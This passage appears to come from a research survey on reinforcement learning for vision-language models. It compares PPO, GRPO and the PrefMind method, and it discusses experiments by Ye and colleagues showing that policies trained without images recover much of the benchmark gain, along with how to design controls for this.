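At 4B and 8B, PPO changed safety and effectiveness much less than GRPO did. If both used the same scalar reward model, as the set-up suggests, the difference must come from the algorithm or its settings, not from the reward model's benchmark score. At 2B, both algorithms produced the trade-off between safety and effectiveness.

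Zou and colleagues propose a different method, PrefMind. Two copies of the policy's model discuss which answer in a preference pair is better. If both choose the answer humans preferred, one copy writes an improved answer and the other compares it with the preferred one. With a 4B model, PrefMind raised the average of eight test scores by 2.4 points, while PPO raised it by 1.1 and GRPO lowered it by 0.4. PPO and GRPO both had higher preference accuracy than PrefMind, but most of PrefMind's training procedure differs from theirs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of accuracy. PrefMind's lead over PPO on the share of SIUO answers that were both safe and effective (43.7% against 43.1%) amounts to one question.

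PrefMind includes a comparison that changes fewer variables. Giving judgment and answer-writing equal weight in training, instead of favouring answer-writing, raised preference accuracy by 1.3 to 1.5 points, but the policy's answers improved less. One simple explanation is that the policy got less training in writing answers.

### Gains without images

Even a genuine improvement in a policy's score may not come from better use of images. Ye and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B for 100 steps on geometry problems, with a reward that checked the answer and its format. They changed only what came with each question. Policies that saw no images in training still recovered much of the usual gain.

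| Shown in training | Gain when tested with images | Gain when tested with a blank image |
|---|---|---|
| The real image | +23.8 points | +1.9 |
| A text description of the image | +17.1 | +2.4 |
| No image | +13.7 | +1.5 |
| A grey rectangle | +12.5 | +1.4 |

The policies trained without images still needed images during testing. On the blank version of the test, they scored close to the untrained policy's 9.0%. Training must therefore have made them better at using skills they already had. Learning the answer format explains little of this improvement, because training without images still recovered just over half of the gain on questions where the untrained policy already gave a readable answer.

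Suppose that two reward models raise a policy's score by 24 and 20 points, and that training without images would have raised it by 13. Only the remaining gains of 11 and 7 points can reflect how well each reward model judges images. None of the comparisons above includes a control run without images. For a learned reward, researchers would need to hide the images from the policy in one run and from the reward model in another, because either could be ignoring them. Ye and colleagues' results come from an answer checker, so the size of the effect may differ with a reward model.

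Longer training can widen the gap between test scores and visual skill. In two runs of 400 steps with real images and a trainable image encoder, accuracy on the geometry test rose from 17.5% to 43.6% and 45.3%. Ye and colleagues also tested whether the policy could find a named point in a plot and read its coordinate. Each item had two versions that differed in one visual fact, and the policy had to get both right. Accuracy on this task fell from 45.5% before training to 40.7% and 41.3%. A 7B policy trained on real images for a shorter time improved by 3.5 points on the same task, so the loss isn't inevitable.

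The researchers then built questions that can't be answered without looking at the image, such as the x-coordinate of the lowest point in a plot. With the same kind of reward, a 7B policy's accuracy on new and more crowded plots rose from 42.5% to 87.5% after 100 steps. By step 30, training with real images had raised accuracy to 74.0%, while training with grey rectangles had produced almost none of that gain. When the real images came with a text description that gave away the answer, the gain was nearly two thirds smaller. Tests like this could separate reward models that teach a policy to look at the image from those that improve its answers only in other ways. So far the evidence covers coordinate plots and related pointing tasks, which are much simpler than the diagrams in MathVerse or MMMU.
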